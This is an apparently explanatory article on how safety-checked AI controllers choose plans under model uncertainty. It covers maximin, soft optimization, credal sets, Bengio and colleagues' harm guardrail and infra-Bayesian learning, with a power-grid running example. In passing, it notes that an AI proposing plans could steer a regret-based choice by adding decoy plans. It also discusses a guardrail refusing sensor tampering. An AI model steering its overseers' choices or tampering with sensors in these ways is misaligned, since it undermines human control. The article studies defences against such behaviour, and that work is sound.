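# Worst-case planning and soft optimization when an AI's world model may be wrong

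## Uncertain world models in guaranteed safe AI

Worst-case planning and soft optimization are two ways for an AI system to choose actions when its model of the world may be wrong. A worst-case planner considers several models and chooses the plan whose worst result across them is best. A soft optimizer keeps to the kinds of action that people already trust and favours the highest-scoring ones only moderately. Both methods are relevant to guaranteed safe AI, a family of proposals under which a powerful AI system may act only after its behaviour has been checked against a mathematical model. The check gives little assurance if the model is badly wrong, and a model of people, markets or ecosystems will almost certainly be wrong somewhere.

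### A guarantee relative to a model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named and defined this family of approaches in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They object that current practice relies on testing, which can find failures but cannot put a limit on those that remain. They propose a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of what follows from an AI's actions. The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes, or probabilities of outcomes, are acceptable. The verifier shows that the AI meets the specification, ideally with a proof that outsiders can check, or otherwise with an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

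One proposed example of guaranteed safe AI is a system that screens DNA and other biological sequences before anyone synthesizes them. The specification requires it to reject sequences that could go into a pathogen or a toxin. The world model relates molecular structure to disease. The verifier has to show for each sequence that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative bound. If the world model is wrong about a molecule's biology, the verifier can still prove that the molecule meets the bound.

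In the formal definition, a policy π maps the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation (ordinarily, the set has one member). A specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1, ψ(π, m), which the verifier computes or estimates. The system qualifies if this number falls in a permissible range. The calculation does not compare m with the real world, so a proof about ψ(π, m) remains valid however badly m describes it.

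Dalrymple and colleagues try to close the gap by requiring the model to cover every future effect of the system that matters to the specification. Where feasible, the model should also over-approximate, which means allowing for more behaviour than the world will show. A bound that holds for everything the model allows then holds for the real world too. But meeting this requirement is up to the people who build the model, and the verifier cannot enforce it because it has access only to the model.

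*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), a research programme drawn up for ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has the same dependence. Its sample specification requires a probability below one in 10,000 that the AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Both outcomes, with the controller and without it, come from running the world model. Human teams audit the model beforehand, and it then serves as "ground truth" for the certificate.

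ARIA has since changed several parts of its plan. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis (May 2026), Ammann explained that £18 million meant for machine-learning work would go to modelling and verification tools, and that an early international consensus on deploying AI behind such checks had become less likely. The approach still has the same weak point. Ammann argues that as AI systems take over more of the search for proofs, people place more of their trust in the specifications and the assumptions around them, and must audit those carefully. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also lists world models with formal guarantees as a priority, but acknowledges that they remain hard to construct.

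An obvious objection is that the world is too complex for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give several replies. They point out that every strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. This is true, but it doesn't help decide what a controller should do when an assumption fails. They also argue that the most worrying AI systems are those that could carry out complicated plans reliably, which presupposes a world predictable enough to model. This inference seems weaker. Such an AI's success would show that the AI can predict the world, perhaps using a network that nobody can read, whereas a verifier needs a model that people can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves concede that accuracy and readability may conflict in models of human behaviour.

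Their most useful reply is to include the model's unreliability in the guarantee. Suppose the model errs with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A policy proven safe relative to the model is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 99 percent if ε is one in 100,000, but about 37 percent if ε is one in a thousand. For some systems, a designer may be able to measure something like ε. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites research in which agents learn world models with a measurable abstraction error, the gap between a simplified model and the system it simplifies.

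The formula has two limits. First, it needs a value of ε that holds for the steps the chosen policy actually takes. A planner that searches hard for high scores may end up in the situations where the model is most wrong, so an error rate measured under ordinary operation can be far too low. Second, the formula bounds how often things go wrong, but not how badly.

Monitoring during operation gives some protection against errors in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest comparing observations with the model's predictions and handing control to a trustworthy backup system when the two disagree. This works when the early signs of error are mild, but it is too late when the first sign is the catastrophe itself. The rule that picks the plan therefore still has to provide some of the protection.

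### Uncertainty with and without probabilities

Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty to which one assigns no probabilities, unlike the roll of a fair die, where each face has a probability of one in six. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates the difference with an example that goes back to Daniel Ellsberg, in which an urn holds ninety marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. A bet that pays 1 if a marble drawn at random is red has an expected value of 1/3. If the bet pays on blue instead, its expected value could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and the description of the urn gives no reason to favour one figure over another.

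A strict Bayesian would pick a figure anyway, but the urn is famous because many people don't bet as if they had one. They would rather bet on red than on blue, and they would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". The first preference makes sense only if red is likelier than blue, and the second only if red is less likely, so no single probability can justify both. A range of probabilities can, if people are also averse to bets with unknown odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a competing explanation from Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in which people suspect that whoever offers the bet can manipulate the odds. Modeling that suspicion requires only ordinary precise probabilities.

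A credal set represents such a range mathematically as a closed, convex set of probability distributions, all treated as possible. For the urn, it contains every distribution that gives red a probability of 1/3 and divides the remaining 2/3 between blue and yellow. In the definition de Cooman gives in his lecture slides on imprecision, "convex" means that every weighted average of two distributions in the set is also in the set. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, so some member attains the smallest expected value. Each member assigns ordinary probabilities to outcomes, but the members themselves have no probabilities. *Imprecise Probability I*, a forum post, describes this as combining Knightian and probabilistic uncertainty.

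The lower expectation of a plan is its smallest expected value over all members of the credal set. It is 1/3 for the bet on red and 0 for the bet on blue, since there may be no blue marbles. Maximin, the rule behind worst-case planning, selects the plan with the highest lower expectation, which here is the bet on red.

Guaranteed safe AI allows for both kinds of uncertainty, and its proponents use the Knightian kind where prediction is hopeless. An accurate and readable model of a human being is probably out of reach, so Dalrymple and colleagues would have the world model specify a set of ways each person might behave and the verifier establish safety for all of them. Dalrymple treats the starting conditions of a deployment similarly, requiring the bound on harm to hold for every condition in an infinite family, without weighting them by likelihood. We assume here that a reasonable set exists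 and that the controller has it, and set aside how a designer would choose it.

Soft optimization starts instead from a base distribution, which is a distribution over actions that the designer trusts to be safe on average. One example is the set of plans that experienced power grid operators have chosen, weighted by how often they chose each one. The designer does not trust every individual action, since operators make mistakes and some of their rarer choices may be terrible.

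Soft optimization deliberately keeps selection close to the base distribution. For example, a controller might draw at random from the top-scoring tenth of the operators' plans, whereas an ordinary optimizer would take the highest-scoring plan it could construct. Such a controller is called a quantilizer. Its appeal is a guarantee that its expected harm is at most a fixed multiple of the expected harm from the base distribution.

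### Three errors

The value of a plan depends on how likely each outcome is and on how good that outcome would be. For a plan p and a model m,

V(p, m) = Σ m(o | p) · u(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, m(o | p) is the probability of o if the AI follows the plan, and u(o) is the score of the outcome. A designer can go wrong about either factor, and about m in two quite different ways.

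The mildest case is uncertainty within the set, where the credal set contains the true model but the designer does not know which member it is. For example, the designer of a grid controller may have two plausible models of how demand responds to prices, one of them correct, and no basis for assigning probabilities to them. Whichever member is true, the plan's expected value is at least as high as its lower expectation.

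An unmodeled error is a way the world can behave that no member of the credal set describes. When one occurs, the worst-case lower bound is no longer guaranteed, because the minimum was taken over the wrong models. Realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses, rules out such errors. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that an agent that is part of its world cannot rely on this assumption, because it is smaller than the world and has no room for an exact model of a world that includes itself.

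A Bayesian learner without realizability still predicts nearly as well as its best hypothesis, and its extra logarithmic loss never exceeds a bound set by that hypothesis's initial weight. But its beliefs may oscillate forever, its estimates of an average may be arbitrarily bad, and its attempts to identify causes may fail. Planning requires averages and causes, so a good record of prediction is weak evidence that the planning is sound. Yu (2026) surveys 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and likewise concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish that a world model is safe to act on.

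A misspecified value is a fault in u, or in the safety specification that replaces it, and it can lead to a bad plan even when the world model is perfect. *New paper* (2015), in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers, gives the example of an agent that must make money on the stock market and whose utility function has no term for a market crash. If a crash is profitable, the agent has no reason to avoid one.

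Dalrymple and colleagues call the general pattern Goodhart's law. A measurable proxy for harm may track real harm well in normal circumstances but stop tracking it once a strong optimizer targets the proxy. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate to be used safely with a capable planner. They also allow for a set of specifications instead of just one, which would let a designer treat uncertainty about values much like uncertainty about models. This approach would still miss any consideration that every specification in the set omits.

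The stock-market case shows the difference between a misspecified value and an unmodeled error. If the value is misspecified, the agent may forecast the crash exactly and still go ahead, because u gives the crash no weight. An unmodeled error occurs when u would count the crash as a disaster but every m assigns it zero probability. Fixing the first means asking people what they care about, while fixing the second means learning more about markets. Both errors affect the calculation in the same way, by giving a high computed value to a plan whose real value is low.

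### Five plans and two models

Suppose, for example, that a controller must choose one of five plans for running a regional power grid over the next day. The base distribution is how often human operators pick each plan. The designer has two models of the grid, M1 and M2, and each gives every plan an expected value, which is negative if the plan does net damage. The credal set consists of M1, M2 and all mixtures of the two.

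| Plan | Base probability | Value under M1 | Value under M2 | Value in the true world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 0.30 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 0.15 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 0.04 | 20 | −10 | −10 |
| E | 0.01 | 12 | 11 | −100 |

A mixture assigns a weight to each model and averages their values with those weights. Under an even mixture, plan D is worth 5. As the weight moves from M1 to M2, the value of D falls from 20 to −10. A designer with good evidence for one particular weight would have an ordinary problem of risk, but the designer in this example has no such evidence.

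For plans A to D, the true world is M2, a member of the set, so the only error that affects them is uncertainty within the set. This uncertainty is greatest for plan D, where the models disagree by 30 points, and the disagreement itself is a warning. Every member of the credal set values plan E between 11 and 12, but its true value is −100. The true world therefore lies outside the set, and the models' close agreement on E does not reveal this. The −100 can be read equally well as an unmodeled error, such as a cascade of failures across the grid that neither model represents, or as a misspecified value, such as a blackout at a hospital that both models predict but the scoring leaves out.

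The base distribution is imperfect too, since the operators choose E one time in a hundred. Still, the designer can trust it in the sense that a controller that imitated the operators would average 3.15 in the true world, even with the rare disaster included.

The designer knows every column except the last when the controller has to choose a plan. Maximin uses the two columns of model values and ignores how often people pick each plan. Soft optimization uses the base probabilities and one column of estimated values, which may come from M1, M2 or some combination. Which rule should the designer use to pick the plan, and which of the errors does each rule guard against?

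## Building a set of models and choosing the best worst case

A worst-case guarantee covers only the models in the credal set, so it can be no better than the choice of set. A designer can build the set from ranges that experts give, the statistical error around a fitted model, all the ways people might act, or the theories that remain plausible after Bayesian updating on the data. A power grid controller would probably need several of these sources.

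### Where the models come from

In the simplest method, experts give a range for each uncertain quantity, and the set contains a model for every combination of values. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) describes a climate policy study by Robalino and Lempert that did this. The researchers fixed what they knew well, such as the pre-industrial concentration of carbon dioxide, but allowed any elasticity from 0 to 0.1 for the effect of energy costs on economic growth. There were too many combinations to run, so they used a search algorithm to find 1,611 that could represent the rest.

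The endpoints of a range are hard to justify. In *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, Halpern and Leung (2012) object that any set draws a sharp line between possible and impossible models, and that an agent rarely has grounds for drawing it in one place rather than slightly further out. This matters for worst-case planning because a plan's worst case usually lies at the end of a range, where the experts' judgement was most arbitrary.

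A divergence ball starts from one model fitted to data and adds every model close to it. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities. For a fitted model m̂ and a limit β, the set is

C = { m : Σ m(o) · log( m(o) / m̂(o) ) ≤ β }.

Suppose the fitted model m̂ gives a transmission line a 1 percent chance of failing today. With β = 0.01, the set includes failure probabilities up to about 2.7 percent. More data justify a smaller β, which shrinks the set. The set covers errors in estimating how likely the outcomes that m̂ allows are, but it leaves out any failure the modellers never thought of. If m̂ gives an outcome zero probability, every model that allows that outcome is infinitely far from m̂, so no choice of β brings such a model into the set.

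When a designer leaves people's behaviour open, as Dalrymple and colleagues propose, the model works like a nondeterministic automaton, which lists the possible moves without assigning them probabilities. One system can combine strict physical models for its sensors with open choice for its users. The method can be extremely pessimistic. If a million households can each draw up to 10 kilowatts, the set includes the case in which they all do so at once and demand 10 gigawatts. There may be no plan that works in that case. The designer then has to assume some limit on how many households draw full power at once, and this assumption can be wrong.

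### A harm bound from plausible theories

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use the data to decide which models belong in the set. They picture a committee whose members each hold a theory of the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if the right member is in the minority. If the committee instead uses the highest harm estimate from any member, its estimate is never lower than the right member's. But then a single member with an implausible theory can block every action, so the committee should consider only members whose theories are still plausible given the data.

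To define "plausible", they rank the theories by posterior probability, the probability of each theory given the data. A theory stays in the set if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posteriors of itself and every theory ranked above it. For example, if α is 0.1 and four theories have posteriors of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, the first two stay, since 0.3 is about 33% of the combined 0.9. The third drops out because 0.08 is only about 8% of 0.98, and the fourth drops out because it has only 2% of the total. A guardrail built on the set refuses an action if the probability of harm under any remaining theory exceeds a chosen threshold.

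Now let P* be the prior probability of the true theory, meaning its probability before any data. If α is smaller than δ · P*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the following holds at every time step and in every situation:

P(harm | true theory) ≤ max P(harm | theory), taken over the plausible theories.

The proof relies on the fact that the inverse of the true theory's posterior probability does not rise on average as data arrive. The chance that the posterior ever falls below δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ. As long as the posterior stays above that level, it exceeds α, and the true theory stays in the set.

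The bound holds even when the data are not independent samples from a fixed distribution, but it assumes exact posteriors and a countable list of theories that includes the true one, which is the realizability assumption again. The designer must also guess P* to choose α. If the true theory had a prior of one in a thousand and the designer wanted 95 percent confidence, α would have to be below 0.00005, and the set could become very large.

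Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler result for independent samples. After enough observations, it suffices to consult the single theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. The theorem doesn't specify how many observations are needed, so a designer cannot tell when the protection begins.

An experiment tested these guardrails on a slot machine with ten arms. The average payout of each arm depended on a hidden string of ten zeros and ones, which the agent learned about by pulling arms. The machine exploded if a payout went over a limit, which put profit in conflict with safety. Each episode lasted at most 25 pulls, and results were averaged over 10,000 episodes. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died and earned little. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and the agent often died.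 At intermediate values, it performed much like a simpler guardrail that averages predicted harm over the posterior, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse.

This is weak support for the method. The agent gave each of the 1,024 possible strings the same prior, so the theorem's guarantee applies only if α is below 1/1,024, which is at the cautious end of the scale. The experiment also shows that the threshold is easy to set too high. Many agents died even when the guardrail used the true theory and allowed a 10 percent risk per action, because taking a 10 percent risk 25 times gives a 93 percent chance of death.

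The plausible set has an advantage over a single best theory when the data can't yet distinguish between theories. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the sensors record harm. The two fit the data equally well until somebody tampers with the sensors. If α is small enough, both very probably stay in the set until then. The guardrail can then refuse the first attempt at tampering, provided tampering is harmful under the first theory.

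### Probability and Knightian uncertainty in one formalism

A grid controller needs to assign probabilities to equipment failures but leave people's choices about power use open, without assigning them probabilities. The original thesis of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, by Dalrymple, calls for a single framework that represents both, with convex sets of distributions as its basic objects. A set containing one distribution represents ordinary probability, and the set of all distributions over the permitted outcomes represents completely open choice.

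Suppose, for example, that the chance of a storm tomorrow is 0.3. Without a storm the risk of a blackout is 0.01, and in a storm it is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.4, depending on how people respond to a request to save power. The overall risk then lies between

0.7 · 0.01 + 0.3 · 0.1 = 0.037 and 0.7 · 0.01 + 0.3 · 0.4 = 0.127.

The result is again a set of distributions, so it can serve as the input to another step. Mathematicians call a construction that chains steps in this way a monad. The version Dalrymple favours also lets the probabilities in a distribution add up to less than one, which allows for processes that never finish.

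Dalrymple's reason for not putting a probability on everything is that some spaces of possibilities don't come with a probability measure, or even a standard notion of "uniform" from which to build one. He adds that researchers working on the theory of programs independently arrived at almost the same structure as Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, whose infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning with sets of distributions.

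One difficulty is that the order of events now matters. An opponent who calls a fair coin before the toss will match it half the time, but one who calls it after seeing the result can always avoid a match. In ordinary probability, a modeller can draw two independent quantities in either order. When some choices are left open, the modeller also has to track what each choice may depend on. Participants at the programme's first workshop listed this among the unsolved problems.

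The current thesis, by Ammann, keeps both kinds of uncertainty. It describes a path from deterministic models through probabilistic ones to "imprecise probabilistic models", which include credal sets. But ARIA's near-term work has moved away from systems like the power grid. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he stopped the programme's machine-learning arm just before applications closed because general AI models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon acquire most of the needed abilities anyway. ARIA then announced on its programme page that it would not go ahead with a planned second funding call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment.

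As of October 2026, the programme has £59 million in funding and is due to end in late 2027. Ammann directs it, and Dalrymple advises. Its applications now concentrate on cybersecurity, and ARIA's funding page lists a rolling call, open since 4 September, for teams that build critical software with machine-checked proofs. Worst-case reasoning suits this work well because a proof of security should hold whatever an attacker sends. But the cybersecurity work will probably provide little evidence about the mixture of storms and household behaviour that a grid controller faces.

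### The maximin choice

Once the designer has a credal set C, the maximin rule picks the plan

p* = arg max over p of [ min over m in C of V(p, m) ].

In the grid example, a plan's value under any mixture of M1 and M2 lies between its values under those two models, so its lowest value always occurs under M1 or M2 and there is no need to check the mixtures separately.

| Plan | Average with weight 0.8 on M1 | Lower expectation |
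|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 |
| B | 5.8 | 5 |
| C | 7.8 | 7 |
| D | 14 | −10 |
| E | 11.8 | 11 |

A designer who gives M1 a weight of 0.8 and averages would choose plan D, whose average value is 0.8 · 20 + 0.2 · (−10) = 14. A designer using maximin would reject D because of the −10 and choose E, which guarantees 11 if the true model is in the set. D has the higher average only when M1's weight is above 21/29, or about 72 percent, so a designer unsure whether to use 70 or 75 percent could not settle between two very different plans. Maximin doesn't need the weight, and it avoids D, whose real value is −10, but E will turn out badly for a reason that neither model includes.

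Gilboa and Schmeidler made the formal case for maximin in 1989 by showing which preferences it represents. Several of their axioms, as Halpern and Leung present them, are common to most decision theories. The agent can rank any two options, ranks them consistently and is not indifferent among all of them. It never prefers an option that is worse in every state of the world, and its preferences do not change abruptly when the odds change slightly. The two axioms that distinguish maximin concern hedging.

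In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on blue and a bet on yellow each have a lower expectation of 0. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives a 1/3 chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so the mixture has a lower expectation of 1/3. The axiom of ambiguity aversion requires such a hedge between equally good options to be at least as good as either one.

Expected-utility theory has a stronger axiom, independence, which rules out any gain from hedging. It requires that mixing two options with the same third option never changes which is better. A maximin agent violates this axiom because it considers blue and yellow equally good, yet mixing blue with yellow gives a worst case of 1/3, while mixing yellow with itself gives 0. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require independence only when the third option pays the same in every state, since a constant payment can't hedge anything.

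An agent satisfies all these axioms exactly when it ranks options by lower expectation over some set of distributions. The set is unique if it is closed and convex, which is one reason to define credal sets as closed and convex. The theorem supports using a rule of this form for anyone who accepts how the rule treats hedging. It doesn't show that the agent's set fits the world, since an agent with an absurd set also satisfies the axioms.

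### Planning over several steps

Real controllers make many decisions in a row. The standard model for this is a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. In a robust version, each state s and action a has a set P(s, a) of possible distributions over the next state. Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) showed how to compute the best worst-case policy by working backwards from the end:

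V_t(s) = max over a of min over m in P(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + Σ m(s′) · V_{t+1}(s′) ].

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward and V_{t+1}(s′) is the guaranteed value of continuing from state s′. At the last step the continuation values are known. For each earlier state and action, the planner finds the distribution that gives the lowest expected continuation value, then chooses the action whose worst case is best. The inner minimum is easy to compute for common sets such as intervals and KL balls, so the calculation takes little more computation than ordinary planning.

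The recursion gives the exact worst case only if the set is rectangular, meaning that any combination of local distributions, one for each state and action, is itself a possible model. Suppose instead that households respond to prices either strongly all day or weakly all day. A plan gains 10 points in the morning if the response is strong and loses 2 if it is weak, and in the evening the figures are reversed. The plan is worth 8 points whichever model is true. The recursion takes the minimum for the morning and the evening separately, which pairs a weak morning with a strong evening and gives −4. A planner using it would reject the plan in favour of doing nothing.

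The value −4 is still a valid lower bound, because the factored set contains the original one, but it is far too low. To get the right answer, a planner would have to keep track of the fact that the morning and the evening depend on the same unknown, and the problem would no longer split into small pieces.

Factoring by action similarly removes the benefit of hedging, because each action has its own set and the worst distribution can depend on the action the controller actually takes. Tossing a coin between two actions doesn't help, just as the hedge on the urn would fail if someone could swap the marbles after seeing the coin. The planner can therefore compare actions one at a time, which makes the computation easy, but factoring also adds pessimism when two actions depend on the same unknown fact.

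### Regret, satisficing and the charge of excess caution

Many people find maximin too cautious. Mogensen and Thorstad object that it gives the most extreme models in the set too much influence over the choice. In the grid example, no plan does better under M2 than under M1, so maximin selects the same plan as a designer who is certain of M2. Maximin also ranks a plan worth 11 under both models above one worth 30 under M1 and 10 under M2, although the second plan has the higher expected value whenever M1 gets more than 5 percent of the weight.

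Minimax regret chooses the plan whose largest regret across the models is smallest. A plan's regret under a model is how much less value it achieves than the best available plan under that model. Halpern and Leung illustrate the rule with a robot that has fallen down some stairs while delivering a thousand cupcakes. Either one cupcake has broken, which the client will accept, or ten have, which the client won't.

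| Action | One broken | Ten broken | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Check the box | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 |

Under maximin, the robot goes back, because going back cannot lose anything. Under minimax regret, it checks the box, which seems more sensible here. On the grid, both rules choose plan E. Its largest regret is 8, because D would have earned 8 more under M1. The largest regret of D is 21, and those of A, B and C are between 12 and 16.

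Halpern and Leung give each model a weight, with the most credible model at 1, and multiply its regrets by that weight. The weights depend on how well each model has predicted the observations so far. With equal weights, the rule is ordinary minimax regret, and as the evidence comes to favour one model, it approaches expected-utility maximization. If M1 has weight 1 and M2 has weight 0.25, the same ratio as 0.8 to 0.2, the largest weighted regret of D is 0.25 · 21 = 5.25. The figure for E is 8, so minimizing the largest weighted regret means choosing D. E becomes the better choice once the weight of M2 rises above about 0.38.

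A weakness of all regret rules is that adding a plan can change how they rank the others. Suppose the grid example also includes a reckless plan F, worth 40 under M1 and −30 under M2. F's high value under M1 raises E's largest regret to 28, while D's stays at 21. Minimax regret now chooses D over E, even though F itself has the largest regret of any plan, at 41. If an AI system proposes the plans, it could steer the choice by adding ones that nobody would pick. Maximin is immune to this because a plan's lower expectation does not depend on the other plans. In decisions with several stages, the modeller must also choose which plans to measure regret against, and *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) separates these from the plans still open to the agent.

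Robust satisficing means choosing a plan that performs acceptably across a wide range of models, rather than searching for the best plan. Analysts at the RAND Corporation developed tools for applying it to long-term policy. Suppose that a value of 6 on the grid is acceptable. Plans C and E then pass under every member of the set, while Plan D passes under mixtures that give M1 at least 53 percent of the weight. Whether Plan D qualifies depends on what counts as a wide range.

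Any answer seems to need a way of measuring how much of the set a plan covers, and Mogensen and Thorstad suspect that such a measure is really a probability distribution over models. They consider the reply that the models in the set are not rival candidates for the truth, so a measure over them wouldn't be a probability, but they doubt that this will persuade everyone. They also note that satisficing may permit a plan that is worse than another in every case. Here it permits C, which both models rank below E.

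Maximin is cautious, but it has the strongest case for a controller that must carry a safety guarantee. It gives a minimum value for the plan that holds under every model in the set, and a safety certificate needs that kind of bound. Low regret doesn't provide one, since a plan worth −95 has a regret of only 5 if the best alternative is worth −90. Regret is more useful for deciding how much benefit to give up when choosing among plans that have already passed a worst-case safety check. One system can use both. Dalrymple lists adversarial minimization and regret calculations among the operations that a specification language should offer, and cites Halpern and Leung's weighted rule.

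### Sets that are too wide or too narrow

A set that is too wide makes the controller too cautious. Suppose the designer adds a third model to the grid example, in which any departure from plan A leads to a shutdown worth −50. Maximin then chooses A, which guarantees 4. The slot-machine guardrail was similarly cautious with α near zero, when it refused almost everything. Designers can notice this problem before deployment because the calculated guarantees for useful plans are very low. They can also remove one model at a time and see whether the choice changes. If a single implausible model determines every decision, it deserves a closer look. Bengio and colleagues list excess caution as an unsolved problem with their method, and suggest that demonstrations of harmless behaviour by a mentor might limit it.

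If the set of models is too narrow, the real outcome can be worse than the guaranteed worst case. With M1 alone, the controller would choose plan D expecting 20 and get −10. The warning signs are observations to which every model in the set assigned low probability, or average results that keep falling below the lower expectation. A designer can check for these signs in data held back from the fitting, and can also search for failures directly. In the last step of the RAND method, analysts search the full range of parameters for cases in which the recommended policy fails, then revise the policy or the set.

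Overall accuracy is a poor test of whether a set of models is wide enough. In the slot-machine experiment, larger values of α still gave harm estimates above the true probability most of the time. But Bengio and colleagues found that the same settings usually underestimated the danger of actions whose true harm probability was one half. The good overall result came from actions that were fairly safe. A designer should therefore check the bound separately on the most dangerous actions, as far as there are data on them. There may be no such data for plan E, which the operators rarely choose.

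## Learning with sets of models: the infra-Bayesian procedure

A controller that runs for years should learn from what it observes. A standard Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis about its environment, and shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predict well. The strongest results in this theory, like the guardrail of Bengio and colleagues, need realizability, which means that one of the agent's hypotheses has to be exactly right. Infra-Bayesianism keeps the prior but lets each hypothesis describe only part of the environment.

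### Why the true environment is out of reach

If realizability holds, the predictions of a Bayesian agent that keeps to the same policy eventually match what happens, but the agent may still be wrong about what would have happened under a different policy. Without realizability, even its predictions about the policy it follows may never become good. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives the example of an agent that watches coin flips and assumes the coin has a fixed but unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. After seeing h heads in n flips, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next flip.

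If the flips really alternate between heads and tails, the estimate settles at 1/2, which misses the pattern but is a reasonable approximation. Now suppose they come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each run, the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that has just come up, and the next run contains only the other side. After the four heads, for example, it has seen five heads in seven flips and puts the chance of another at 6/9, just before eight tails in a row. Its errors last longer with every run, so more data do not help.

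Adding hypotheses cannot solve the problem in general. The agent has to compute what each hypothesis predicts, so every hypothesis must be computationally simpler than the agent. An environment that contains the agent, or other agents of similar power, is not simpler. Gelb calls this limit irreflexivity. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy compared it to a paradox of self-reference, in which nobody can reliably tell an agent what it will choose if the agent might respond by doing the opposite. A grid controller faces a version of this problem when electricity traders use software that predicts the controller, because the controller can't have an exact model of software that exactly models it.

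A reader of Gelb's post objected that learning does not always require simulation. Suppose an unknown function assigns to every network either the size of the largest group of nodes that are all connected to each other or the size of the largest group with no connections at all. Both are intractable to compute for large networks, yet one query can tell them apart. In a network of n nodes where every pair is connected, the first function gives n and the second gives 1. Someone replied under the post that such cases are contrived, and that no class of hypotheses that people can specify and a machine can feasibly learn will contain an exact description of the real universe. This last claim is a practical judgement, not a theorem, but it is hard to dispute for a system as complicated as a power grid and its customers.

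### Hypotheses that leave things open

Kosoy's simplest example of an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit in an endless sequence is zero. As a credal set, this hypothesis contains every distribution under which the even bits are certain to be zero, with no restriction on the odd bits. The hypothesis would be true even if the odd bits followed a pattern that no computer can calculate.

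If a Bayesian put a prior over the members of this set, averaging them would give a single distribution with definite predictions about the odd bits. Kosoy objects that such an agent is wrongly certain that the world is computationally simple, because all its hypotheses are. An infra-Bayesian agent instead has a prior over many sets. One set may fix the even bits, another the odd bits, and a third the relation between neighbouring bits. If the real sequence lies in one of the sets, the agent can learn this and exploit it.

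An agent needs hypotheses about how the world responds to its actions. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is therefore a function that takes a policy and returns a credal set of distributions over histories of actions and observations. For example, a hypothesis about the power grid might fix the failure rates of transmission lines but leave household demand unspecified.

Hypotheses can also leave out detail that would be impractical to model. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, Gelb's series of posts, describes how a decision process with sets of transition probabilities can represent a much larger ordinary one. Suppose a designer reduces millions of grid states to "normal" and "strained". The chance that a strained grid fails within the hour depends on the omitted details, so the designer uses a range, say 2 to 10 percent. If the chance lies in this range for every detailed state that counts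 as strained, a guarantee proved for the small model also holds for the large one.

Gelb shows what such hypotheses can achieve with a betting game. There are two yes-or-no questions, and each of the four combinations of answers is equally likely. An opponent called Omega picks one question, and the agent can bet on yes, bet on no or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. A Bayesian agent that treats the chosen question as a fair coin expects to gain 5 cents, so it bets. But Omega is good at predicting both the true answers and the agent's bets. The agent would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega can pick one that it will get wrong. Its average result is

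0.25 · 1.10 − 0.75 · 1 = −0.475 dollars.

The infra-Bayesian agent's credal set includes every way Omega's choice of question could depend on the answers, so any way of betting has a negative lower expectation. Declining is worth zero under every member of the set, so the agent declines. A Bayesian could also avoid the losing bets, but only by allowing that its own bets may be correlated with the answers, which would be an odd belief about causes.

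### Worst case within a hypothesis, average across hypotheses

To evaluate a policy π, the agent finds the policy's lower expectation under each hypothesis and averages the results with the prior:

V(π) = Σ ζ(h) · [ min over μ in h(π) of E_μ(u) ].

The sum runs over hypotheses h, ζ(h) is the prior probability of h, and u is the utility of a whole history. The agent picks the policy with the highest V. Kosoy mentions an equivalent construction, which takes one distribution from each hypothesis, averages them using the prior, and collects the results of all such choices in one large credal set. The lower expectation over that set is V(π), so the procedure is still maximin, but over a set that depends on the prior.

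When choosing among the five grid plans, the procedure maximizes ordinary expected value if the models M1 and M2 are separate hypotheses, each a set with one member. If both models belong to one hypothesis, it applies the maximin rule, which chose plan E.

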